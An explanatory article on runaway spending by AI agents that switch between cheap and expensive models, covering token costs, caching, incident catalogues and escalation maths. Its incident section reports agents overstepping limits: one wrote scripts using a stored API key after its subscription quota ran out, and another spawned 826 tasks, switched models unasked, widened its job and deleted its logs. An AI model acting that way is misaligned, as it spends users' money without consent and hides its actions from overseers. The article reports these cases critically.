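# Runaway costs in AI agents that switch between cheap and expensive models

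## How an agent's bill is made up

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result, and then chooses the next action. A coding agent opens a file, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries another change. Each choice requires a call to a model, and the company that runs the model charges for every call. Some models cost at least ten times as much as others, so many developers build agents that do routine work on a cheap model and switch to an expensive one when the work looks hard or goes wrong.

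Switching between cheap and expensive models is meant to save money, but it can also lead an agent to spend a lot while accomplishing little. From outside, a stuck agent looks much like one working on a hard problem. Either may switch to the more expensive model, try again, and perhaps schedule another attempt for later. Because of how providers charge, these small decisions can add up to a large bill.

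### Tokens and context

Providers charge for text by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper in PDF form is about 125,000. Input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes, including its reasoning) are priced separately. For every model on Anthropic's list, an output token costs five times as much as an input one.

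Most of an agent's bill comes from input rather than output, because the model keeps no memory from one call to the next. At every step, the agent's software resends the instructions, the tool descriptions, the task, and all the earlier actions and results. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software bugs with an agent of this kind. The agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code, and input accounted for most of the cost.

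Logs from ordinary use show the same pattern. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median call reread about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, took in 875 new tokens and produced 214.

### The cost of a run

A run is one task from its first model call to its last, including every retry, tool call and subagent (a helper agent that the main agent starts for part of the work). Microsoft, in a post on its cost-control system TokenOps, writes the cost as a sum:

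cost of a run = sum over calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

number of calls = sequential steps × parallel subagents

The first line always holds for token charges, but tools may add their own fees. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 per 1,000 web searches. The second line is exact only if every subagent takes the same number of steps.

The following example task illustrates the sum, and later calculations reuse it. The agent works alone and starts with 20,000 tokens of context. Each step produces 500 tokens of output and adds 2,000 tokens to the context, including that output and the tool's result. A tier is a price and capability level in the set of models an agent may use. This example has a cheap tier, which costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and an expensive tier, which costs ten times as much for each.

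The first call reads 20,000 tokens and the fortieth reads 98,000. Together, the forty calls read 2.36 million tokens and write 20,000, which costs $2.46 on the cheap tier and $24.60 on the expensive one. Reading accounts for $2.36 of the $2.46.

Eighty steps cost $8.12 on the cheap tier, so twice the steps cost 3.3 times as much. For n steps the input is 20,000n + 1,000n(n − 1) tokens, and the second term, which grows with the square of n, overtakes the first after 21 steps. (Bai and colleagues call the growth of input exponential. With steady additions it is quadratic, which is bad enough.)

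These assumptions are fairly close to practice. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, context grew by an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per step, and mean output was 690 tokens on Claude Code and 415 on Codex. Sessions had a median of 15 steps that followed a tool result and a mean of 74, so forty steps is fairly long but ordinary. The example leaves out compaction, in which the agent's software replaces a history that has nearly filled the model's limit with a short summary. This happened in about a tenth of the sessions. Compaction limits the cost of each call but not the number of calls.

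A single large item in the context can cost more than the rest of the run. If the tenth step returns a 125,000-token research paper, the remaining thirty calls reread it, which costs $3.75 on the cheap tier. Trimming the context to save money can instead raise the bill. In one experiment that *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites, removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again. Because step count and context length are hard to treat separately, *TokenCast* (2026), a method for forecasting an agent's token use, models them together.

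Subagents can lower or raise the bill. They can lower it because each one starts with a short context. On the cheap tier, four subagents that each take ten steps from the same 20,000-token start cost $1.26 in total, compared with $2.46 for one agent that takes all forty steps, ignoring the calls that coordinate the subagents. But the number of subagents can grow quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand. A thousand of these ten-step subagents would cost $315 on the cheap tier and $3,150 on the expensive one.

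### What caching changes

All of these figures assume that the provider charges full price for every token, every time. In practice, when a request begins with text that the provider has recently processed, the provider can reuse the stored work and charge less. On most models Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price to read it back. With those multipliers on both tiers, and a cache that never misses, the illustrative task costs this much:

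| Run | Cheap tier | Expensive tier |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps, no caching | $2.46 | $24.60 |
| 80 steps, no caching | $8.12 | $81.20 |
| 40 steps, caching | $0.45 | $4.49 |
| 80 steps, caching | $1.20 | $11.97 |

Caching cuts the cost of the forty-step run by 82%. The quadratic term shrinks but does not disappear, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the cost by 2.7. Measured savings are somewhat lower. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) gave web-research tasks to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that caching cut the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Even with caching, rereading is the largest item in the bill. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, and those discounted tokens made up 59.5% of the cost, compared with 29.2% for new input and 11.2% for output.

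The discount is also easy to lose. OpenAI's cache, for example, requires the beginning of the new request to match the stored text exactly, and Lumer and colleagues warn that a timestamp in the agent's instructions or a changed set of tools is enough to break the match. Zhu and colleagues also saw misses begin once a session had been idle for five minutes, and after an hour almost every call missed, which matters for agents that wake on a timer. On the cheap tier, the fortieth call of the illustrative task costs about 1.5 cents with a warm cache and 12.5 cents after a miss. If every call stored text and none read it back, the run would cost $3.05, more than with no caching. A worst-case estimate should therefore start from the uncached figures or higher.

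### How the illustrative prices compare with real ones

These illustrative prices match real ones closely. Anthropic lists its small model, Haiku 4.5, at $1 and $5, and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra at the same prices as Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1, respectively. Top-tier prices have since fallen slightly. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported a cut to $8 and $40 on 9 November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's newest top model at the same prices. On either model, the forty-step task costs $19.68 without caching. OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Luna for $0.10 and $0.50, well below the illustrative cheap tier, so an agent that switches from Luna to GPT-6.2 Astra pays 80 times as much per token.

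The ratio between two models' bills can differ from the ratio between their list prices, partly because cache discounts vary by model. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens on Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price, while cached tokens on Haiku cost a tenth of the normal price. If storing text in the cache on Fable 5.2 costs the usual 1.25 times the input price, the cached forty-step run costs about $2.23. That is roughly five times the Haiku figure, although the list prices differ eightfold.

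Different models also use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. When CloudZero, a company that sells cost-tracking software, repriced a week of its own agents' work, the same tokens cost $22 on Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet, about $55 on Opus and about $110 on Fable. CloudZero treats the higher figures as minimums because it expects that Fable would have used more tokens. A long context can raise the price per token as well as the number of tokens. For example, OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for long-context requests.

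### Choosing a model

An agent with two or more tiers of model needs a rule for choosing between them. A router picks a model before any model has attempted the request. Microsoft gives the example of RouteLLM, which predicts how difficult the request will be. A cascade, such as FrugalGPT, tries a cheap model first and passes the request to a more expensive one if the answer looks inadequate. Escalation is any move of work from a cheaper tier to a more expensive one, whether a cascade makes it at the start of a run or the agent makes it halfway through.

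A fallback is a switch to another model because the chosen one is unavailable, regardless of how hard the task is. If the replacement is more expensive, an outage raises the bill even though the work is the same. Anthropic also uses the word for a switch to a less capable model when its safeguards flag a query on cybersecurity or biology.

Luzzardi's *We Upgraded to a Frontier Model and Our Costs Went Down* describes a working system with most of these parts, an agent that the company Mendral uses to investigate failures in automated software builds. A Haiku model first checks whether a failure has a known cause, as 3,187 of about 4,000 failures did in one week. New and doubtful cases go to Opus, which forms a hypothesis and sends Haiku subagents to read the logs. A full investigation costs about 25 times as much as a case that Haiku settles. Luzzardi says the subagents cannot start subagents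 of their own because that would risk runaway costs.

### Expensive runs and runaway runs

In a runaway run, spending continues but no longer brings the task nearer completion, whereas a run that is only expensive is still making progress. Microsoft deliberately created a small runaway run by giving a research agent a search tool that returned real web results with the text cut off and the prices masked. The agent could not finish, so it kept searching. Each search was a reasonable response to the unsatisfactory result before it.

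The size of a run's bill is a poor guide to whether its costs ran away. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median session cost $0.61, the mean was $9.70, and one session in a hundred cost more than $178. Presumably somebody wanted much of the work in that top one percent. Knowing the task doesn't settle the question either, since Bai and colleagues found that runs on the same task differed by up to thirty times in total tokens.

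An agent's actions give a better indication of whether its spending is useful. When Bai and colleagues ranked four runs of the same model on the same bug by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while repeated viewing and editing of the same files increased sharply. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 bugs that all eight failed to fix than on the 230 that all of them fixed. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. The researchers think this is probably because models cannot reliably recognise a task they cannot solve. Repetition does not prove that spending is wasted, however. An agent may reread a file five times and find the fault on the sixth, so it may become clear only afterwards whether the spending was useful.

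Wasted steps also tend to be the most expensive, because they come when the context is longest. If the illustrative agent takes its last useful step at step 40 and continues to step 80, the 40 wasted steps cost $5.66 without caching, more than twice the $2.46 for the first 40.

Without caching, a single run of the forty-step task by one agent on the cheap tier costs $2.46. Escalation raises the price of each token, retries add calls, and work that the agent starts by itself adds whole runs. These effects multiply. If the same task runs on the expensive tier, with three full attempts per run and a timer that restarts it every hour for a day, the uncached cost rises to $1,771, although no single call costs more than about a dollar.

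## What recorded incidents show

The best evidence on runaway agent costs is a catalogue in *Token Budgets*, published in June 2026 by Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher. It lists 63 confirmed incidents in which an agent spent more than its user intended, the largest of which cost about $2,150. News reports describe much larger bills, up to $1.8 million, but usually give less evidence of what the agent did.

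Very little of this evidence concerns switching between models. None of the eight mechanisms Khan lists is a move to a more expensive tier. Only one of the individual cases below includes such a move, and the report of it is poorly sourced.

### How Khan built the catalogue

Khan searched 21 open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that developers use to build or run agents, including LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen. Each had at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) in January 2026. Each also either offered some kind of budget or token limit, or had an issue (a user's fault report) whose title mentioned runaway spending.

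Khan searched those projects for issues containing words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". An issue qualified if it gave a dollar loss or a jump in token use, if it described how the failure happened, or if a maintainer acknowledged the problem. Of 167 candidates, 110 qualified.

Only 63 of those 110 rows are incidents, meaning that a user reported an overrun with symptoms that others could reproduce. The other 47 are supporting entries. In 28 of them a maintainer conceded that a budget control was missing or broken, in 14 a user asked for a control that did not exist, and 5 are borderline. Khan's counts of mechanisms cover all 110 rows, so they include requests and admissions as well as overspending:

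| Mechanism | Rows | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | 12 |
| Costs hidden or misreported | 22 | 9 |
| Context growth | 13 | 7 |
| Storage growth | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control in the software | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several subagents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

Retry loops are the largest group, with about a quarter of the rows. In the second-largest group, the user could not see what the agent was spending, or saw a wrong figure. These faults matter even where they cost nothing directly, because a spending limit that relies on a wrong figure will also be wrong.

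In one extreme case of context growth, a component of the agent framework Mastra that observes the agent's work could send up to two million tokens in a single model call. Other cases come from a deliberate choice. A maintainer of the smolagents framework explained that the team had decided against shortening the record of each step because doing so "would introduce silent errors". That decision is reasonable, but it means users pay for the extra tokens.

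Even a feature meant to save money can start a loop. Two rows in the catalogue describe loops in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during compaction, the summarising of a long history. In one, a user lost $235 in four days. The other refers to at least ten more reports of the same pattern between August and December 2025. The catalogue also includes the opposite fault, where a multi-agent example in the documentation of Pydantic AI, another framework, failed because it hit the framework's default token limit.

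Projects often fixed these bugs quickly, several within two days. But Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. That is partly a result of the method, since an overrun that never happens rarely leads to a bug report.

### How far the counts can be trusted

Two people labelled the issues independently. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was high for the type of issue (0.837) but only 0.44 for the mechanism. The raters agreed well about hidden costs (0.78) and fairly well about images and other media (0.65), but the boundaries between the other mechanisms were unclear.

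The count of 27 retry loops is rough because the categories overlap. An agent that retries also lengthens its context, and an agent that delegates may have subagents that retry. Another reader could reasonably classify a fair number of the incidents differently, which is why Khan calls the eight-way division exploratory.

The higher figure also does not measure agreement on Khan's count of 63 incidents. The raters sorted issues into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments and feature requests. Those labels do not correspond to Khan's division of the 110 rows into 63 incidents and 47 supporting entries, which Khan describes as an editorial grouping. Under the raters' labels, 82 of the rows are bugs, so "roughly sixty to eighty" would be a safer figure to remember than 63.

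Khan writes that the most frequently recorded failure is a budget check that works for one agent but breaks when several spend at once, because each subagent sees enough money left and all of them spend it. This hazard is real, but the claim fits the counts poorly, since the hazard accounts for the 11 delegation rows, well behind retry loops. Khan had built a software library that prevents this error, which may explain the emphasis.

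The catalogue cannot show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for their cost problems and nobody knows how many runs those projects' users completed without trouble. The search also left out closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent, projects in languages other than English, and incidents that companies recorded only internally. The yearly totals (18 cases in 2023, 25 in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 15 in the first four months of 2026) may reflect little more than growing use of agents.

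To test how much the selection mattered, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without first checking them for cost problems. Khan pulled 3,461 issues, read 186, and found 63 that qualified, coincidentally the same number as in the original set. They came from 12 of the 20 projects. One person did all the labelling, and for more than half of the issues saw only the title and first comment. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the problem is limited to the original 21 projects. It doesn't measure the share of runs affected.

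The losses are mostly modest. The $2,150 case, from a user of the search assistant Danswer, dominates the catalogue's total, and many rows give no dollar figure. The recorded losses may be small because public bug reports tend to come from individuals and small teams, who notice a loss of a few hundred dollars. Large companies have bigger budgets and more reason to keep quiet.

### Cases with first-hand evidence

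Individual cases can show the sequence of events, which a catalogue mostly cannot. The table lists the main cases roughly by strength of evidence.

| Case | Reported cost | Period | Evidence | More expensive model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex agent that switched to a paid key | $453 | One day | User's billing export and transcript | No sign of it |
| Agent scanning the DN42 network | $6,531 | About a day | Blog post by a witness | None reported |
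| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Under an hour | Security firm's anonymous case | None reported |
| Amazon coding project | $1.8 million | Nearly five months | News report | Not known |
| Codex agent with 826 child tasks | $78,000, estimated | Not established | One news report, logs deleted | Yes |
| Loop between agents | $47,000 | Eleven days or four weeks | Conflicting retellings | Not known |

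The best-documented case is also the smallest. In July 2026 a developer divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of OpenAI's Codex, all on a ChatGPT subscription. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that one session used up its quota and the screen showed a message to buy credits or try again on 25 July. The agent instead wrote scripts that called OpenAI's paid service directly, using a key from the application's settings file. The scripts could also call Google's Gemini, and both companies charged for the work.

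The agent's instructions were to continue until its batch was complete. They prohibited using the ChatGPT website but did not mention the paid service, because dev112 had not considered that the agent might use it.

The OpenAI billing export lists 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens in one day, for about $453. The requests cost an average of about 24 cents each, so no single one would have looked alarming. Codex's own log contained none of these requests, because the scripts ran as separate programs. The developer found the spending on the billing dashboard. The account had a $600 spending limit, but the bill for the month came to $812.47, and the account had automatically recharged from the payment card three times. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a $1,000 case that also involved automatic recharging.

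This evidence is strong because the transcript, which shows the agent writing the scripts, can be checked against the export, which shows the calls. OpenAI's support staff also confirmed that calls of this kind count as paid use. However, the Gemini key also served a live application, so dev112 could not tell how much of the Gemini bill came from the agent.

The agent switched from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was running on a subscription, to paid calls to the older GPT-5.5. It built this fallback itself after losing access to the first model, whereas a cascade switches models based on the difficulty of the work. The extra cost came from moving from a subscription to per-token billing.

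A larger case involved DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026), a witness, described it on 13 May in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. According to the post, a user called JertLinc3522 opened an issue on the network's code site on 9 May and turned out to be an AI agent trying to scan the network. The post puts the bill from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, at $6,531.30.

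The fullest explanation of the bill comes from a later article, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). It reports that the agent rented five large machines for a job that a $10-a-month server could have done. When the deployment failed, the agent reran it, and each attempt created more machines and load balancers (which distribute traffic among machines). AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

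The size of the bill fits that explanation. Spread over five machines and 24 hours, $6,531 is about $54 per machine per hour, far more than Amazon charges for a machine of that size. Duplicate machines, network traffic or both must account for most of the bill. Traffic may have contributed, because Lan Tian's post has the headings "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" and "Gaslighting the AI Agent". Cross also says that people on the network tried to exhaust the agent's context and mislead it. Some of the cost may have come from strangers trying to increase it.

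Cross wrongly names Lan Tian as the person who ran the agent. Lan Tian describes somebody else's agent arriving on the network. The mistake makes the account of the repeated deployments less certain, but it does not undermine the $6,531.30 figure, which comes from the original post.

As described, this bill was for machines rather than tokens, so a limit on model spending would not have affected it. Codex's subscription quota was also ineffective, because it stopped the session while the scripts kept spending elsewhere. In both cases, the most obvious meter did not cover the spending.

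### Larger bills with thinner evidence

The accounting agent, reported by Mandiant, is the most dramatic case from a credible organisation. Mandiant is Google's security and incident-response firm and bases its reports on its own investigations. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news article about Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), brought the case to a wider audience. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) later retold it in detail.

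According to Churchill, a global financial-services company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent met a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to force a correction, making more than 15,000 "high-cost API calls" in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. The agent could also write to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

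These numbers work out to about $3.33 per call and more than four calls per second, which is unusual for a loop. On the illustrative expensive tier, $3.33 buys 333,000 input tokens, several times the context of a normal forty-step run. A single agent that waits for each answer before acting could hardly send four such requests every second. Either many copies were running in parallel, or many of the calls went to other paid services. This matters when designing a limit, because a cap on steps per agent would not limit the total spending of a hundred agents running at once.

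Mandiant is well placed to know what happened and had no evident reason to invent the case. But the company in the case is anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare its bill with its logs. The case is good evidence that a loop can be very fast, but the exact figures are less well supported.

Amazon's bill was much larger and built up much more slowly. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on Claude for a failed coding project, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That averages about $12,000 a day. The total doesn't show whether the money went to a loop or to a large amount of ordinary work that nobody wanted.

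The average is not unusual by the standards of AI companies. Cross (2026) writes in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers were reportedly each using more than $7,000 of tokens a day, at standard prices, in the summer of 2026. Two of them would have used more than the whole Amazon project. The agent is not always the cause of an unexpected bill. The same article mentions that OpenAI promised refunds after an investigation into overbilling on one of its services.

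The most repeated story has the weakest support. In it, a group of agents supposedly kept talking to one another until the bill reached $47,000. One retelling gives the loop's length as eleven days but also lists four weekly totals, which add up to $25,658. The remaining $21,342 might be for infrastructure or for spending outside those weeks, or one of the figures may be wrong. Many retellings come from companies that sell cost controls, and a large figure helps them advertise. Loops between agents are possible, but this bill is not a reliable basis for estimating what one costs.

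### What the agents had in common

In the cases where we know what happened, the trouble began with an ordinary obstacle: a deployment failed, a tool could not format a record, or a subscription ran out. The agent then tried again or found another way, which is what people usually want. One participant in the discussion of dev112's post found it useful that Codex tried several ways of connecting to GitHub when the first was blocked. This persistence becomes expensive when the next method costs money and the agent has not been told to ask first.

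The people paying also tended to learn about the spending from sources other than the agent. The developer with the Codex sessions found it on a billing page, and the agent's log would not have helped. This delay matters more when the spending is fast. Checking the accounts weekly would probably have caught Amazon's project months earlier, but it would have been too slow to stop $50,000 from being spent in an hour.

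### Escalation between tiers

Only one of these cases, which Cross estimates cost $78,000, includes an automatic move to a more capable model. According to Cross, a user asked Codex on 10 July 2026 to check a program's interface. The agent started on GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning. It then created 826 child tasks, switched to GPT-5.6 Sol/Ultra without asking, and expanded the job to include login systems, security audits and release work.

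This account has several weaknesses. The agent reportedly deleted most of its own logs, and the user recovered about 2,550 threads without the detailed record of what happened in them, so nobody can establish why the agent changed models. Cross is inconsistent about the software, calling GPT-5.5 an early test build in one place and the Codex program the test build in another. Cross is also the writer who misidentified the owner of the DN42 agent.

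One group of 104 child tasks reportedly logged 147.9 billion tokens. Even if that group accounted for the entire $78,000, the price would be only 53 cents per million tokens, about half the normal input price of the illustrative cheap tier. Heavy caching could explain the low price, or the counters may have counted the same tokens more than once. Either way, the $78,000 is an estimate, not a billed amount.

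If the account is broadly right, the change of model probably raised the cost less than the number of tasks did. At the illustrative prices, moving from the cheap tier to the expensive one multiplies the cost of a task by ten, while running 826 tasks of similar size instead of one multiplies the total by 826. A total of $78,000 works out to about $94 per child task, which would have been an unpleasant but bearable price for the whole job.

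Khan's catalogue adds no clear example of escalation to a more expensive model. Khan derived its eight mechanisms from reading the issues, so escalation could have emerged as a ninth if it had been common. But the search terms Khan lists include "recursion" and "infinite loop" and nothing like "escalation", "router" or "fallback". An agent that kept retrying on a more expensive model would probably appear under retry loops, and the text might not mention the change of model. The catalogue also does not cover closed products, which may do more of this switching automatically.

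There is therefore only one documented case, and it is doubtful. This is too little evidence to conclude that escalation is a common cause of runaway bills, and the record has too many gaps to conclude that it is rare. The argument for limiting escalation rests mainly on the price difference between tiers. Developers can improve this evidence by recording which model answered each call and why the agent chose it. Without that record, they can't tell from the bill whether the cause was an escalation that went wrong or some other loop.

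## Deciding whether a cheap-first design saves money

A cheap-first agent runs the cheap model on every task and the expensive model on some of them. Whether this costs less than using the expensive model throughout depends mostly on how many tasks escalate. The calculation is simplest for a single pass, where the cheap model attempts the task once and something checks the result. If the result fails, the expensive model redoes the whole task.

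### The break-even escalation rate

For a single pass, the average cost is:

expected cost per task = cheap cost + escalation rate × expensive cost

The forty-step task from the running example costs $2.46 on the cheap tier and $24.60 on the expensive one. If a fifth of tasks escalate, the average is $2.46 + 0.2 × $24.60 = $7.38, a saving of 70%. If half escalate, it is $14.76. Setting the expected cost equal to the expensive cost gives the rate at which the saving disappears:

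break-even rate = 1 − (cheap cost ÷ expensive cost)

With a tenfold price difference, that is 90%.

This formula assumes that a failed cheap attempt costs the same as a successful one, but an agent that can't do a task often keeps trying. Suppose every task that escalates first uses 80 cheap steps, which together cost $8.12. Such a task costs $32.72, which is $30.26 more than one that the cheap model completes. The design would save $22.14 per task if nothing escalated, so the break-even escalation rate falls to 22.14 ÷ 30.26, or about 73%.

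A router avoids the failed attempt altogether and pays for only one model. Ignoring the small cost of the router itself, the three designs compare as follows:

| Tasks that use the expensive model | Cascade | Cascade with 80-step failures | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7.38 | $8.51 | $6.89 |
| 50% | $14.76 | $17.59 | $13.53 |
| 90% | $24.60 | $29.69 | $22.39 |

The costs in the formula should come from measured runs, because list prices can give a very inaccurate picture of actual costs. *Auto Routing Benchmark*, from LiteLLM, which makes software that routes requests between models, ran 300 prompts through three of Google's Gemini models. The middle model's output price was a quarter of the flagship's, which would put the break-even rate at 75%. But it wrote far more reasoning tokens, so it was only 2.7 times cheaper in practice, and the true break-even rate was about 63%. The cheapest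 model wrote no reasoning tokens and was 37 times cheaper than the flagship, compared with eight times cheaper by list price. With the cached costs worked out earlier for Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.2 ($0.45 and about $2.23), the break-even rate is about 80%.

A cascade can stay under the break-even rate and still save little. In the running example, one that escalates 85% of tasks saves $1.23 a task, or 5%, but the user gets the cheap model's answer, which may be wrong, on the other 15%.

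### What checking adds

A person or program has to check whether the cheap model's answer is good enough, which adds a cost to every task, including those that don't escalate. If the check costs v, the expected cost per task rises by v and the break-even escalation rate falls to 1 − (cheap cost + v) ÷ expensive cost.

Suppose the expensive model reads the finished forty-step history, about 100,000 tokens, and writes a 500-token verdict. That costs about $1.03, so the average cost at a 20% escalation rate becomes $8.41 and the break-even rate drops to 86%. Checking by repetition costs much more. In a method called self-consistency, the cheap model does the task several times and the system escalates if the answers disagree. Five attempts cost $12.30 before any task escalates, which lowers the break-even rate to 50%.

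Mistakes by the check can cost more than the check itself. Suppose the cheap model solves 80% of tasks. A perfect check would escalate the other 20%. A check that catches 90% of the failures but also rejects 10% of the good answers escalates 26%, for an average cost of $8.86, and lets through wrong answers on 2% of tasks. False alarms add up quickly because most of the cheap model's answers are good. If the check rejects 30% of them, it escalates 42% of tasks and the average cost rises to $12.79.

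### Signals that trigger escalation

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), classifies designs partly by the information they use. A router uses only the request and information about the models. A cascade can also use the cheap model's answer, and there are four common ways to judge that answer.

The cheapest way to decide when to escalate is to use the model's own token probabilities. As a model writes, it computes a probability for every possible next token. If it puts nearly all the probability on one token, it is in some sense confident, whereas an even spread suggests doubt. The system averages this confidence over the answer and escalates when the average falls below a threshold. This needs no extra call because the probabilities come from the call that wrote the answer. But the method was designed for short answers.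 An agent's forty-step run contains 20,000 output tokens, so one bad decision could easily have almost no effect on the average.

A trained correctness predictor is a small model that has learned from past tasks which answers were right. It costs very little to run, but someone has to collect and label the examples, and it may fail on tasks unlike those examples.

A second model can also act as a judge. This works for almost any task, but judges are inconsistent. When LiteLLM showed its judge the same two answers in the opposite order, the judge changed its verdict on 32% of pairs. On questions with a known answer, it agreed with the answer key 90% of the time. Even so, if the cheap model is right on 80% of tasks and a judge wrongly rejects a tenth of those correct answers, the escalation rate rises by eight percentage points.

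The fourth signal is an automated test, such as a program's test suite or a check that the totals in a spreadsheet agree. Tests use machine time but few tokens, and their results depend on what the work does, not on how convincing it looks. Where good tests exist, they are usually the best choice. But they cover only what somebody thought to test, and many tasks, such as writing a research summary, have no comparable test.

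### FrugalGPT and RouteLLM

Two early systems established the main designs. The first, *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), was a cascade with a trained predictor that scored each answer. Its models came from a set of 12 commercial ones whose prices differed by up to a hundredfold. In the main example, the task was to decide whether a financial headline meant the price of gold was going up, down or neither. The system first sent the headline to GPT-J, a small model, and accepted the answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried a second small model, J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate, because the small models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong.

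The best-known figure from that work is a cost saving of up to 98% while matching GPT-4's accuracy. It depends on March 2023 prices and on tasks that take one short call each, such as sorting headlines. These are very different from a forty-step coding task.

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) built routers instead. They trained small models to predict whether a strong model would beat a weak one on a given request, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. The router sends the request to the strong model if that model's predicted chance of winning is above a threshold, which the developer sets to control spending. Running the router added at most 0.4% to the cost of generating answers with GPT-4.

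The reported savings were 3.66-fold on open-ended questions, at 95% of GPT-4's quality, and about 1.4- to 1.5-fold on two sets of exam and maths questions. These ratios compare the router with one that chooses at random and reaches the same quality, not with sending everything to GPT-4. On the open-ended questions, the best router sent 13.4% of requests to GPT-4, while random choice had to send 49%. The saving over using GPT-4 for everything would be larger, about sevenfold, but with some loss of quality.

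The routers did much worse on unfamiliar work. Those trained only on Chatbot Arena votes were close to random on the exam and maths questions. With about 1,500 labelled exam questions added, less than 2% of the training data, the best router had to send about 35% of exam questions to GPT-4 for the same quality, down from 45%. So a developer can probably improve a router a great deal by adding a modest sample of their own tasks to its training data.

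### When escalation is worth its price

A low score says that the cheap model will probably fail. It doesn't say that the expensive model will succeed, and escalation only pays if it does. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, treats this as a problem of spending a budget well. At the best threshold, the expected gain in quality from escalating is just worth the price of the expensive call. If a correct result has a known dollar value, the rule becomes:

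escalate if (expensive model's chance of success − cheap model's chance) × value of success > expensive cost

Suppose a correct result is worth $100 in the running example. Escalating costs $24.60, so it has to raise the chance of success by at least 24.6 percentage points to break even. On one task, the cheap model has a 20% chance of success and the expensive model has a 25% chance. On a second task, the chances are 50% and 95%. An agent that uses a score tracking the cheap model's chance of success will escalate the first task before the second, although escalation adds $5 of expected value on the first and $45 on the second, before subtracting its cost.

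This happens because some tasks, such as a vague request or a bug that depends on missing information, are hard for every model. They get a low score and escalate, and then the expensive model fails too. Every model that Bai and colleagues tested failed on the same fifth of the bugs. If a fifth of an agent's tasks were like that, escalating them all would add $4.92 to the average cost per task without solving any of them. A better signal would predict the difference between the two models' results. Moslem and Kelleher describe a translation system, RouteLMT, which estimates how much the large model would improve on the small one.

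Bouchard tested cascades on eight models and five benchmarks and found little benefit from using more than two models at a time. A fixed chain, which tries the models from cheapest to most expensive until one is confident enough, saved less than the best two-model cascade on every benchmark. Longer cascades that could skip models did better than the fixed chain but brought no practical gain over two models. This is a good reason to start an agent with two tiers, as each further tier adds another attempt to pay for and another threshold to set.

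Bouchard also compared the cascades with a simple router, which chose a model from the text of the question alone. The table shows how much each design saved compared with always using the most accurate model, while keeping at least 90% of that model's accuracy:

| Benchmark | Best two-model cascade | Fixed chain of models | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.7% | 59.3% | 73.7% |
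| TriviaQA (trivia) | 74.5% | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 79.5% | 66.7% | 81.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 15.1% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 56.1% | 41.4% | 64.9% |

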